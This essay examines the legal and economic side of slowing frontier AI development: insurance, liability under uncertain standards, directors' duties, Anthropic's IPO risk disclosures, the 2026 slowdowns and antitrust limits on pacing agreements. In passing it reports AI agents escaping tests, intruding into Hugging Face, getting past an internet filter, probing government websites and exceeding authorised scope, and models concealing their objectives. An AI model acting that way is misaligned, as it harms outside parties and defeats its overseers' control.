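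Insurers can also act quickly, without waiting for a new law. When ransomware losses soared in 2020 and 2021, many cyber insurers began to refuse companies that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides a password. But those insurers had thousands of claims to learn from, and frontier AI has produced few.

Many insurers have responded to this uncertainty by excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for ordinary business liability policies that exclude harm caused by generative AI. W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, which applies to any use of AI. Developers can't learn from these exclusions which precautions would make them safer, because companies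 lose cover regardless of how careful they are.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own standard. It plans to revise the standard every quarter, which is often enough to keep up with new models. However, the standard is mainly for businesses that sell or use agents, not for laboratories that test unreleased models for their ability to hack.

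Insurers negotiate large policies privately, so outsiders can't compare what OpenAI and Anthropic would pay for the same cover. If these prices were public, they could show how dangerous insurers think each developer is.

The size of the risk is another obstacle. In 2025 OpenAI reportedly had cover of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one account put the figure much lower. The proposed ARCH Act deals with disasters that cost more than $1 billion. Insurers also depend on accidents being largely independent, so that premiums from customers who avoid accidents can cover the losses of those who don't, but a flaw in one widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day.

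The United States had a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, federal law has required operators of large reactors to carry private insurance, and it now also makes them share any accident costs above that coverage. If one company's reactor fails badly, all the others pay, so they have a reason to watch one another. Congress could require the same of frontier AI developers. It would take a law because insurers can't force developers into a common fund.

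### Agreements between governments

A standard that binds only American and European developers might just move risky work elsewhere. Axios reported that on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. The Chinese government calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November.

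A channel for incidents lets one government warn the other that an AI agent has escaped, or ask whether an attack was deliberate. That could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but it doesn't give developers in either country guidance on how to contain a test. Even if the dialogue produced a standard, that standard would not normally bind private companies until each government put it into national law. Both governments also want their own companies to lead, so each may suspect the other of proposing limits it doesn't intend to enforce.

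The Cold War offers a hopeful precedent. In the 1960s American and Soviet warships repeatedly harassed one another at sea, and some collided. In 1972 the two governments signed an agreement that set rules for ships operating close together and banned simulated attacks on the other side's vessels. These rules, which were close to literal rules of engagement, came from people who commanded ships. Naval officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents.

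The officers of both navies already knew what a near-collision looked like, but today's American and Chinese negotiators would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. California and the European Union already define the term differently.

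## How does legal uncertainty change one firm's decision to slow down?

No standards body, auditor or treaty will soon settle how long a company should test a frontier model, so each developer has to decide whether to release a model now or hold it back for a few more weeks. The law doesn't specify how long to test either, but it influences the decision because a company may have to pay outsiders it harms. A vague law can lead a company to test for too long or hardly at all.

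### Two more weeks of testing

In *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee studied firms that must choose how careful to be before they know what a court will require.

Suppose a developer can test a finished model for up to four more weeks, at $10 million a week. The expected harm to outsiders is $80 million with no extra testing, $50 million after one week, $35 million after two, $30 million after three and $28 million after four. The combined cost of testing and expected harm is lowest at two weeks, because a third week would cost $10 million and prevent only $5 million of expected harm.

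If everyone knew that courts required exactly two weeks of testing, the developer would test for exactly two weeks. It would pay $20 million for testing and owe no damages, whereas stopping after one week would cost it $60 million in testing and damages.

Now suppose nobody knows what a court will require. The table shows two possibilities, with amounts in millions of dollars. With "steep odds", each extra week of testing makes the developer much less likely to be liable, while with "flat odds" it barely changes the likelihood.

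| Weeks | Testing | Expected harm | Total cost | Chance of liability, steep odds | Developer's cost, steep odds | Chance of liability, flat odds | Developer's cost, flat odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 100% | 80 | 30% | **24** |
| 1 | 10 | 50 | 60 | 90% | 55 | 29% | 24.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | **55** | 50% | 37.5 | 28% | 29.8 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 10% | **33** | 27% | 38.1 |
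| 4 | 40 | 28 | 68 | 0% | 40 | 26% | 47.3 |

With steep odds, the developer tests for three weeks, one week too many. The third week lowers its expected damages by $14.5 million, but only $2.5 million of that comes from making the model safer. The other $12 million comes from a 40-percentage-point drop in the chance of being held liable for the remaining $30 million of harm.

With flat odds, the developer does no extra testing. The first week would cost $10 million and prevent $30 million of harm, but it would reduce the developer's expected damages by only $9.5 million.

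Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, give the general formula. Let x be the amount of risk a firm takes, L(x) the harm that others can expect from it, and F(x) the chance that the firm has to pay for that harm. At the level of risk that is best for society, x*, the firm's net gain from taking slightly more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] L′(x*) − F′(x*) L(x*)

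where the primes mean the rate of increase as risk rises. The first part is the share of the extra harm that the firm expects to get away with. The second is what it loses because more risk makes it likelier to pay for all the harm. If the result is positive the firm takes too little care, and if it is negative the firm takes too much.

F(x) covers everything that has to happen before the firm pays, including someone deciding to sue. Even a company with a weak defence may therefore face a low chance of paying. Hugging Face, for example, showed no inclination to sue OpenAI.

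The formula assumes that a careless firm pays for all the harm. But a developer that tested for two weeks when it should have tested for three can argue that most of the harm would have happened anyway. If it had to pay only for the harm that the missing week would have prevented, uncertainty could lead to too little care but not too much. In the example with steep odds, two weeks would then cost the developer $22.7 million and three weeks $30.2 million, so it would stop at two. When an accident either happens or doesn't, though, courts often can't separate the harm this way, so they charge the firm for all of it.

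Raising damages helps only if the odds are flat. Multiplying damages by about 3.6 would make a developer facing flat odds test for two weeks. A developer facing steep odds would still test for three weeks if damages doubled, and a court would have to cut damages by about a third to bring that down to two. A legislature that wants to use punitive damages against AI developers would therefore need to know whether those developers face flat or steep odds.

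The odds probably differ by precaution. A jury can judge a lack of monitoring more easily than a lack of testing, so the law gives a developer a good reason to have someone watch its tests at night and much less reason to delay a release for more testing.

The example also assumes that the developer can pay, which it couldn't after a large enough disaster, and that it knows the odds, which its lawyers can only guess at.

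### When a rival is close behind

While a developer tests, its customers may move to a competitor. This doesn't affect the flat-odds developer's decision, since it wasn't testing anyway. But if each week of delay also costs the steep-odds developer $5 million in lost business, it tests for two weeks rather than three. At $20 million a week it tests for one week, and at $28 million it doesn't test at all.

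A clear legal standard withstands this pressure better. If courts were certain to require two weeks of testing, the developer would still test for two weeks when delay cost $28 million a week, because stopping early would make it liable for all the harm. It would test for less time only if delay cost more than $30 million a week.

Losses of this size are realistic for a large developer. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. A 2 per cent loss would be about $26 million a week. The harm in the example is invented, though, and a real model from such a company might put far more than $80 million at risk.

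A rival gains the customers the developer loses this way, so most of the developer's loss is not a loss to society. Two weeks therefore remains the best choice for society, unless the rival's model is more dangerous or users badly need the developer's new model.

Competition and uncertainty may also explain why some companies ask for regulation. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov point out that a firm gains nothing by complying by a wide margin, but the penalty for a violation may grow with its seriousness. More uncertainty makes both wide compliance and serious violations more likely, so on balance it hurts the firm. They say this is why large companies sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear.

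### Doctors and websites

In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), the economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied how the threat of lawsuits affected the treatment of elderly Americans with serious heart disease. In states that had directly limited malpractice liability, for example by capping damages, hospital spending fell by 5 to 9 per cent, and patients did about as well. Much like the third week of testing, some treatment had apparently protected the doctor more than the patient.

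Later findings are mixed. Frakes and Gruber, in *Defensive Medicine* (2019), studied a rule that stops American soldiers from suing over treatment in military hospitals, and found suggestive evidence that it reduced spending on hospital stays by 5 per cent without hurting patients. But Paik and colleagues, in *Will Tort Reform Bend the Cost Curve?* (2012), found no fall in health spending after Texas capped some damages in 2003.

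These studies examined changes in how much liability doctors faced, not in how clear the standard was. Michael Frakes's *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) comes closer to testing clarity. When some states switched from judging doctors by local custom to judging them by national custom, the gap between those states' treatment rates and the national average shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. Doctors moved towards the new standard whether it meant more treatment or less, and patients' health didn't measurably change. AI developers might respond the same way if courts could tell them whose practice counts, but so far they have no national average to move towards.

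The EU's General Data Protection Regulation shows what can happen when a broad law arrives before anyone knows how strictly officials will enforce it. It took effect in May 2018, with requirements such as "appropriate" security and fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 websites. Within a week of the law taking effect, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, by 15 per cent. By the end of 2018 they were using as many as before.

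Large fines were rare in those months, so the websites may have concluded that the risk was smaller than they had feared. AI developers could conclude the same if the lawsuits of 2026 fail. The comparison is loose, because the regulation also imposed ordinary compliance costs, and dropping an advertising supplier is much easier than postponing a frontier model.

### What directors may do

The decision to delay a model belongs to a company's managers and, if it is important enough, to its board of directors. Directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders. If the board delays a model and profits fall, can shareholders sue?

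Shareholders who sued a company for slowing down would usually lose. Under the business judgment rule, American courts don't second-guess directors who informed themselves, had no personal stake in the decision and honestly believed it was good for the company. In 1968 an Illinois court applied the rule to Philip Wrigley, president of the Chicago Cubs baseball team, after a shareholder complained that his refusal to install floodlights for night games cost the team money. Wrigley thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood, and the court let his decision stand. A board that delayed a model because its agents kept escaping would have a much better business reason than Wrigley had.

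The rule also protects fast companies. If directors read a safety report, discuss it and decide to release the model, shareholders will probably lose a suit over that decision. But the rule governs only what directors owe to the company and its investors, so it wouldn't protect the company from a suit by an outsider whose computers the model had damaged.

Directors do have to inform themselves. In 1985 Delaware's supreme court held that Trans Union's directors had been grossly negligent in approving the company's sale after a two-hour meeting. Delaware, whose law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI, then allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. The exemption doesn't cover bad faith, which includes knowingly letting the company break the law, but it is hard to knowingly break a legal standard when nobody knows what it requires.

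Directors also have a duty of oversight. In 2015 contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries killed three people. The company's board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about problems, and in 2019 Delaware's supreme court let a shareholder's suit go ahead. Boeing's directors faced a similar suit after two of its 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people. That suit settled for $237.5 million.

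An AI company's board should therefore make sure that reports of escaped agents reach it. Anthropic has a safety and risk committee made up of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Such a committee helps directors show that they tried to oversee the danger, but it doesn't oblige them to slow down.

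The oversight duty is also weaker where there is little specific law. In 2009 a Delaware judge dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over their failure to foresee its losses on risky mortgages. He distinguished between failing to stop illegal conduct and misjudging a business risk. Blue Bell and Boeing had to follow detailed safety rules. AI companies have few such rules, so their directors can more easily say they misjudged a business risk.

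### Balancing profit and the public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (Axios, *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). Under Delaware law, the directors must also consider people materially affected by the company's conduct, which would include Hugging Face or anyone else whose computers its agents enter.

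Directors of a public benefit corporation can more easily defend a costly delay, because they can openly accept lower profits for the sake of safety. In 2010 a Delaware judge told the directors of craigslist, an ordinary company, that they couldn't run it on the principle that shareholders' profits didn't matter.

They don't have to, though. Delaware treats the balancing duty as satisfied if the decision is informed and disinterested, and if some person of sound judgment could approve it. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, so Hugging Face could not sue OpenAI on this ground. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to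 pursue humanity's benefit*.

OpenAI accepted a stricter rule when it became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. Under conditions agreed with Delaware's attorney general, its directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security. A committee of the non-profit foundation that controls the company can halt a release. These conditions give directors less room to cite competition as a reason to hurry, though directors could still argue that the mission requires OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals.

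Anthropic relies more on who holds the votes. Its seven founders jointly control 50.1 per cent of them on ordinary matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), so public shareholders couldn't vote down a slowdown. The independent Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the seven directors and helps choose a fourth. But Boston 25 News reports that the trust needs the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control to appoint or remove that fourth director. If the founders wanted to speed up and the trust didn't, the trust might not be able to stop them.

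Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, doubts that such arrangements work. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that people appointed to guard a company's mission can harm investors and achieve the opposite of what they intended. He cites Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, whose independent directors could override its owner, Unilever, on social questions.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public must describe the main risks to its business. If its filing contains a material falsehood or omits a material fact that it had to disclose, investors who lose money can sue under the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that the company was careless. Warning that something "could" happen may also mislead investors if it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, because it had repeated its old risk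 warnings without mentioning a security flaw it had found in the Google+ social network.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company says people could sue it for harm caused by its models, its insurance may be inadequate, and new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them properly. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the insurance industry as a whole may not be able to cover a catastrophe, and that Anthropic's models have become better at concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they are safe "may decline".

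Anthropic says that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a matter of judgement, and that it can't guarantee it will judge correctly (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the passage). This disclosure honestly describes working without a standard. It also protects Anthropic against investors who might later claim that it had promised them safe models, but it would not protect the company against someone who was injured by a model and had never agreed to take the risk.

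The filing also shows why slowing down is expensive. Wang and Soni (2026), who saw a draft, report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic's revenue depends on new models and that the company calls a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Many customers can leave at any time. Anthropic has also committed roughly $500 billion to chips and data centres, the Los Angeles Times reports, and must pay much of it whether or not it uses them. Commitments this large give even a company whose shareholders can't outvote its founders a strong financial reason to keep releasing models.

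The benefits of caution are less certain. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending are unclear. In a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warns that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring public anger and strict regulation on all of them. A careful developer would therefore bear the losses from its own delay and might still suffer from a rival's accident.

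### Who slowed down in 2026

Developers did slow down several times in 2026, though Anthropic also dropped its main promise to do so.

| Announced or reported | Company | Decision | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic | Removed its pledge to stop training more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards | Stopping alone would not help if competitors carried on |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face intrusion |
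| 31 August | Anthropic | Stopped outside hacking evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks | Better security and alignment |
| 15 September | Meta | Delayed a model in its Muse series | Safety and security concerns |
| 25 September | OpenAI | Paused most other work with its most capable models that involved using tools | An agent had got past an internet filter, and OpenAI wanted more safeguards |
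| 28 September | OpenAI | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |

Anthropic's February decision is the clearest case of competition changing a safety commitment. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic said it would not train more capable models unless it could first guarantee adequate safety measures. Under the new policy, according to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training while competitors raced ahead. In terms of the worked example, Anthropic decided that it would lose too much by falling behind and that a less careful rival might do the harm anyway.

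That argument has some merit. But the developer in front loses the least by slowing down. And in a close race, every company can say that it isn't clearly in front, so none of them would ever have to stop.

Removing the pledge may also have reduced Anthropic's legal risk. California's SB 53, which penalizes large developers that break their published safety frameworks, had taken effect less than two months earlier. But Anthropic didn't give this as a reason, and it had published its framework for SB 53 as a separate document, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law influenced the decision.

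The other decisions came soon after things had gone wrong or in response to worrying tests, and they were limited. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. According to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, Anthropic said his call was about future models that could fully automate AI research, not current ones.

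Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks more costly, because OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals were releasing theirs. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) also attributes the decision to poor safety evaluation results. OpenAI has also postponed its stock market listing to 2027, a delay Sam Altman linked to growing safety concerns, according to Clubic.

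Mark Zuckerberg takes Meta's argument further, saying that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because consumers won't buy a dangerous product, Clubic reports. This is plausible for harm to customers, who can go elsewhere, but much less plausible for harm to outsiders such as Hugging Face.

### Was legal risk one of the reasons?

The companies publicly attributed the six decisions to safety, security and competition, and none said it was afraid of being sued or prosecuted. Legal risk may still have played a part. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company takes lawsuits seriously, and by August OpenAI had publicly admitted to an intrusion, and people were already discussing its liability for it.

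A company has good reasons not to mention its fear of liability. Its lawyers' advice is normally confidential, and a plaintiff could later quote an executive who said "we paused because we might have been negligent." Describing the pause as a safety measure helps in court and in public, because it suggests that the company took the danger seriously.

An incident also raises the danger and the legal risk together, so a company might pause right after one whether it cared only about safety or only about lawsuits. Even the trigger for OpenAI's September pause is uncertain. The company pointed to an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.

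Other explanations are less flattering. John Bergmayer, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, told Clubic that companies sometimes act cautiously before a listing because they are unsure of the financial markets' support. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, suggested that some of the warnings might be marketing, according to Dagens PS.

Internal documents would be better evidence of a firm's reasons than its announcements. If California's suit against OpenAI continues, such documents may show whether managers discussed liability when they restarted the tests in July or paused training in August, although OpenAI could withhold its lawyers' advice. A researcher could also look for a developer that slowed down after a court ruled against a competitor, without having had a new accident itself. Such a case would distinguish the effect of legal risk from the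 effect of danger much better than anything that happened in 2026.

Anthropic has already made its position on a longer slowdown public in its prospectus. As thezvi reads it, the company will accept embedded evaluators by itself but will limit the pace of development only if the rest of the industry does too. Roger Alford, a former antitrust official at the Justice Department, thinks the companies want an exemption from competition law because none of them wants to slow down alone.

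## May rival firms lawfully agree to slow down?

A developer that delays a model alone may lose customers to its rivals. If the rivals promise to delay theirs too, each risks losing far fewer customers. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing not to compete.

Suppose Alder and Birch, the two imaginary developers, could each release a better model on 1 March. They agree to wait until 1 June and spend the three months on safety tests. Their customers go without the better models until then, and neither company has to cut its prices, because the other has nothing new to offer. Many of the people who gain from the tests are not customers of either company, such as patients at a hospital that an untested agent would have attacked. In an antitrust case, an American court would count the customers' loss but might refuse to count the patients' gain.

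### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts enforce the section only against unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst ones as crimes, and individuals can face up to ten years in prison. Customers can also sue for three times their losses.

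Some agreements between competitors are illegal in themselves, or "per se". They include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. A plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed and harmed him, and the defendants can't argue that they meant well. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to defend poor clients until the city raised their fees. The court was willing to assume that higher fees had led to better legal representation, but still held the boycott illegal.

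Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", and plaintiffs rarely win these cases. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have had the same benefit.

A pacing agreement can look like a limit on output because each developer promises to produce less than it could. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks a court could treat a limit on the quality or pace of production like a limit on its quantity. The developers would reply that judges have little experience with agreements about the speed of research, and that the per se rule is meant for agreements judges already know to be harmful.

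Developers that agreed to slow down could cite NCAA v. Board of Regents (1984), in which colleges had limited how many football games could appear on television. The Supreme Court judged the limit under the rule of reason, a gentler test than automatic illegality, but the colleges still lost. The Court chose that test because sports leagues can't exist unless rivals agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. Developers can sell AI models without agreeing on anything, so their claim to the same test is weaker.

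### The engineers who refused to compete on price

The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the society said that price competition would lead engineers to produce cheap, hasty designs that endangered the public.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition would endanger the public, without deciding whether the danger was real. Justice Stevens wrote that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable". Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can all kill people if badly made, so he thought an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Sherman Act.

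AI developers who want to slow down together make much the same argument, that competition makes everyone hurry and hurrying causes accidents. A collapsing bridge kills outsiders as well as customers, so the developers would struggle to distinguish their case by saying that the victims of an AI accident would be outsiders.

A better argument for allowing a joint slowdown is that an AI catastrophe could be far worse than any collapsed bridge, so a judge might hesitate to forbid an agreement that seemed likely to prevent one. But experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, and the Supreme Court has left decisions about such exceptions to Congress. In a 2021 case about benefits for college athletes, the Court said it had regularly refused special treatment for agreements that served important social aims.

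The decision still allows some cooperation on safety. The engineers could have published a manual on checking structural calculations, because members who used it would still have competed on price. Similarly, developers can study together why agents escape, as long as each decides for itself when to release its next model. Holland & Knight makes roughly the same distinction.

### Three agreements about cleaner machines

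In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. According to the government, the companies had told California that they couldn't fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. After the state approved devices made by other firms, they fitted controls to the 1966 models. The carmakers denied wrongdoing and settled that autumn, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted how they could share research.

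In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014 they and Daimler had discussed a system that cleans diesel exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, and each let the others know that it wouldn't clean exhaust much better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel.

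The Commission had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, and it cut the fines by 20 per cent partly for that reason. It also told the carmakers that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a standard shape for the AdBlue filler and quality standards for the liquid.

An AI pacing agreement would hold back technology that its members consider dangerous, whereas the carmakers held back cleaner technology. Despite this difference, a safety agreement can also end up limiting safety. If Alder and Birch agree that three months of testing is enough, Alder has less reason to test for four. Delaying a new model could also keep a less safe one in use.

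European law is more open to such agreements than American law, because it can permit a restriction if the benefits are large enough and consumers get a fair share of them. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission allowed makers of more than 90 per cent of Europe's washing machines to stop producing the least efficient ones. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. The companies remained free to build better machines, so an agreement not to release AI models that fail a safety test would be more like this case than a general agreement to slow down.

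### Amodei's essay and the replies

In July 2026 high-ranking employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* says the companies themselves signed it. The difference matters because employees who sign a public letter don't necessarily commit their company to anything.

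Dario Amodei published his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI systems had begun to help build their successors, and OpenAI had lost control of its agents in July. He wanted to leave enough time for safety work without stopping development, and he proposed three steps.

Amodei's first proposal was embedded evaluators, which a company can accept without consulting its rivals. His second was that frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits. For example, a model that could break into computers at a certain rate might have to pass particular safety checks before its developer went further. He also suggested limits on computing power, the kinds of training run, and the use of AI to improve AI.

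The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels of this coordination, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei knew that the second step might be illegal. He wrote that the government should at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

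His rivals answered the same day. Sam Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to embed evaluators at OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither fully endorsed the plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

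Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a proposed class action in federal court in the Northern District of California. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide. The plaintiffs live in Florida and California, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*.

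The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. They are asking for triple damages and an order against the agreement. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they don't object if a company slows down alone or asks Congress for an exemption. No ruling has been reported.

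The complaint says that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). It contains no internal documents or secret witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver proves the companies knew they were coordinating.

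A court can find that rivals conspired even if they acted openly and never explicitly agreed. In the 1930s the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent one letter to eight film distributors, with all eight names at the top. He asked them to stop cheaper cinemas from showing the distributors' best films for less than 25 cents. The distributors largely complied, and nobody proved that they had discussed it among themselves. In 1939 the Supreme Court held that this was enough for a conspiracy, because each distributor knew that the plan depended on the others' cooperation and took part.

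The plaintiffs have a weak case if they rely only on the public statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The Texas manager told the distributors in his letter exactly what to do, and they did it. Amodei didn't say in his essay how much any company should slow down, or when, and supporting a general slowdown doesn't amount to agreeing on specific limits. The firm promise Altman made was about evaluators, and Musk doubted that research would slow at all.

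Lehane's confirmation helps the plaintiffs more, because it shows that three of the companies were working together before the essay appeared. But working together on safety isn't illegal by itself, so the plaintiffs need evidence that the companies also discussed how fast to develop or release models. They can't demand internal documents on that until the judge finds their allegations plausible. Amodei's request for a waiver doesn't prove much, since someone who wants to obey the law would also ask whether a plan is legal.

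The July letter is even weaker evidence, because companies and their staff may jointly ask the government for a law that would restrict competition. The Supreme Court established this in a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against lorries. The same principle protects the parts of Amodei's essay that ask for regulation, but it does not protect a private agreement to adopt the same limits.

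The plaintiffs also have a problem proving harm. Anthropic released a new model soon after the essay, and OpenAI said it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own safety tests. To win damages, subscribers would have to show that a particular improvement would have reached them sooner without the alleged agreement, and estimate what it was worth to them.

The FTC wouldn't have to prove an agreement, because it can act against a company for inviting a rival to collude. In 2006 it settled such a case with Valassis, which printed newspaper coupons and had only one real competitor. On a call with investors, Valassis had explained how it would stop a price war if the competitor cooperated. An essay that asks for a government waiver resembles a private bargain much less than that call did, but executives who discuss specific release dates in public could face a similar case.

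### Which forms of cooperation are riskiest?

No court has ruled on safety cooperation between AI developers, so this ranking is an inference from how courts and regulators have treated other industries.

| Form of cooperation | Example | Antitrust risk | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Alder tells Birch how an agent escaped | Low | Including release dates or plans for future models |
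| Common tests | Both use the same hacking test | Low to moderate | Designing the test to exclude a competitor |
| Capability checkpoints | A model that reaches a set hacking score needs certain safeguards | Moderate to high | Agreeing not to release it, or punishing a company that does |
| Compute limits | Nobody trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power | Very high | Dividing up the permitted amount among the members |

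Sharing incident data is fairly safe under antitrust law because it helps each company protect its own systems and leaves it free to compete. A temporary 2015 law gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging details of cyber threats, but not for sharing their future competitive plans.

Common tests can help buyers compare products, but companies can also manipulate them. In 1980 a fire safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join and vote against approval, and won 394 to 390. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against one of the steel companies in 1988. Developers of closed models could similarly design a safety test that open-weight models are bound to fail.

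The legal risk of agreeing on checkpoints depends on what the firms agree to do when a model reaches one. If Alder and Birch agree that breaking into 1 network in 50 is a danger sign, and each then decides alone how to respond, they have done little more than agree on a test. If they promise each other not to sell a model that reaches this level, they have limited what customers can buy. They could defend that promise as a minimum safety standard, but they would have to show that it improves competition, not only that it protects the public.

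A compute limit restricts production directly. It would also be hard to enforce, because each company would gain by secretly exceeding it. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from the outside as one answering questions about recipes. The companies would therefore want to see one another's computing records, and sharing them would add to the antitrust risk. An outside evaluator could check the records without passing them on, but the limit itself might still be illegal.

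### Protection under existing law

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act covers joint research, including shared testing. Courts must judge such projects under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days pay only actual damages instead of triple. If Alder and Birch opened a joint laboratory to study escaped agents, the Act would probably protect them. But it generally excludes agreements that restrict members' own research, such as a promise to stop training larger models. A 2004 amendment protects standards bodies, but not the companies that take part in them.

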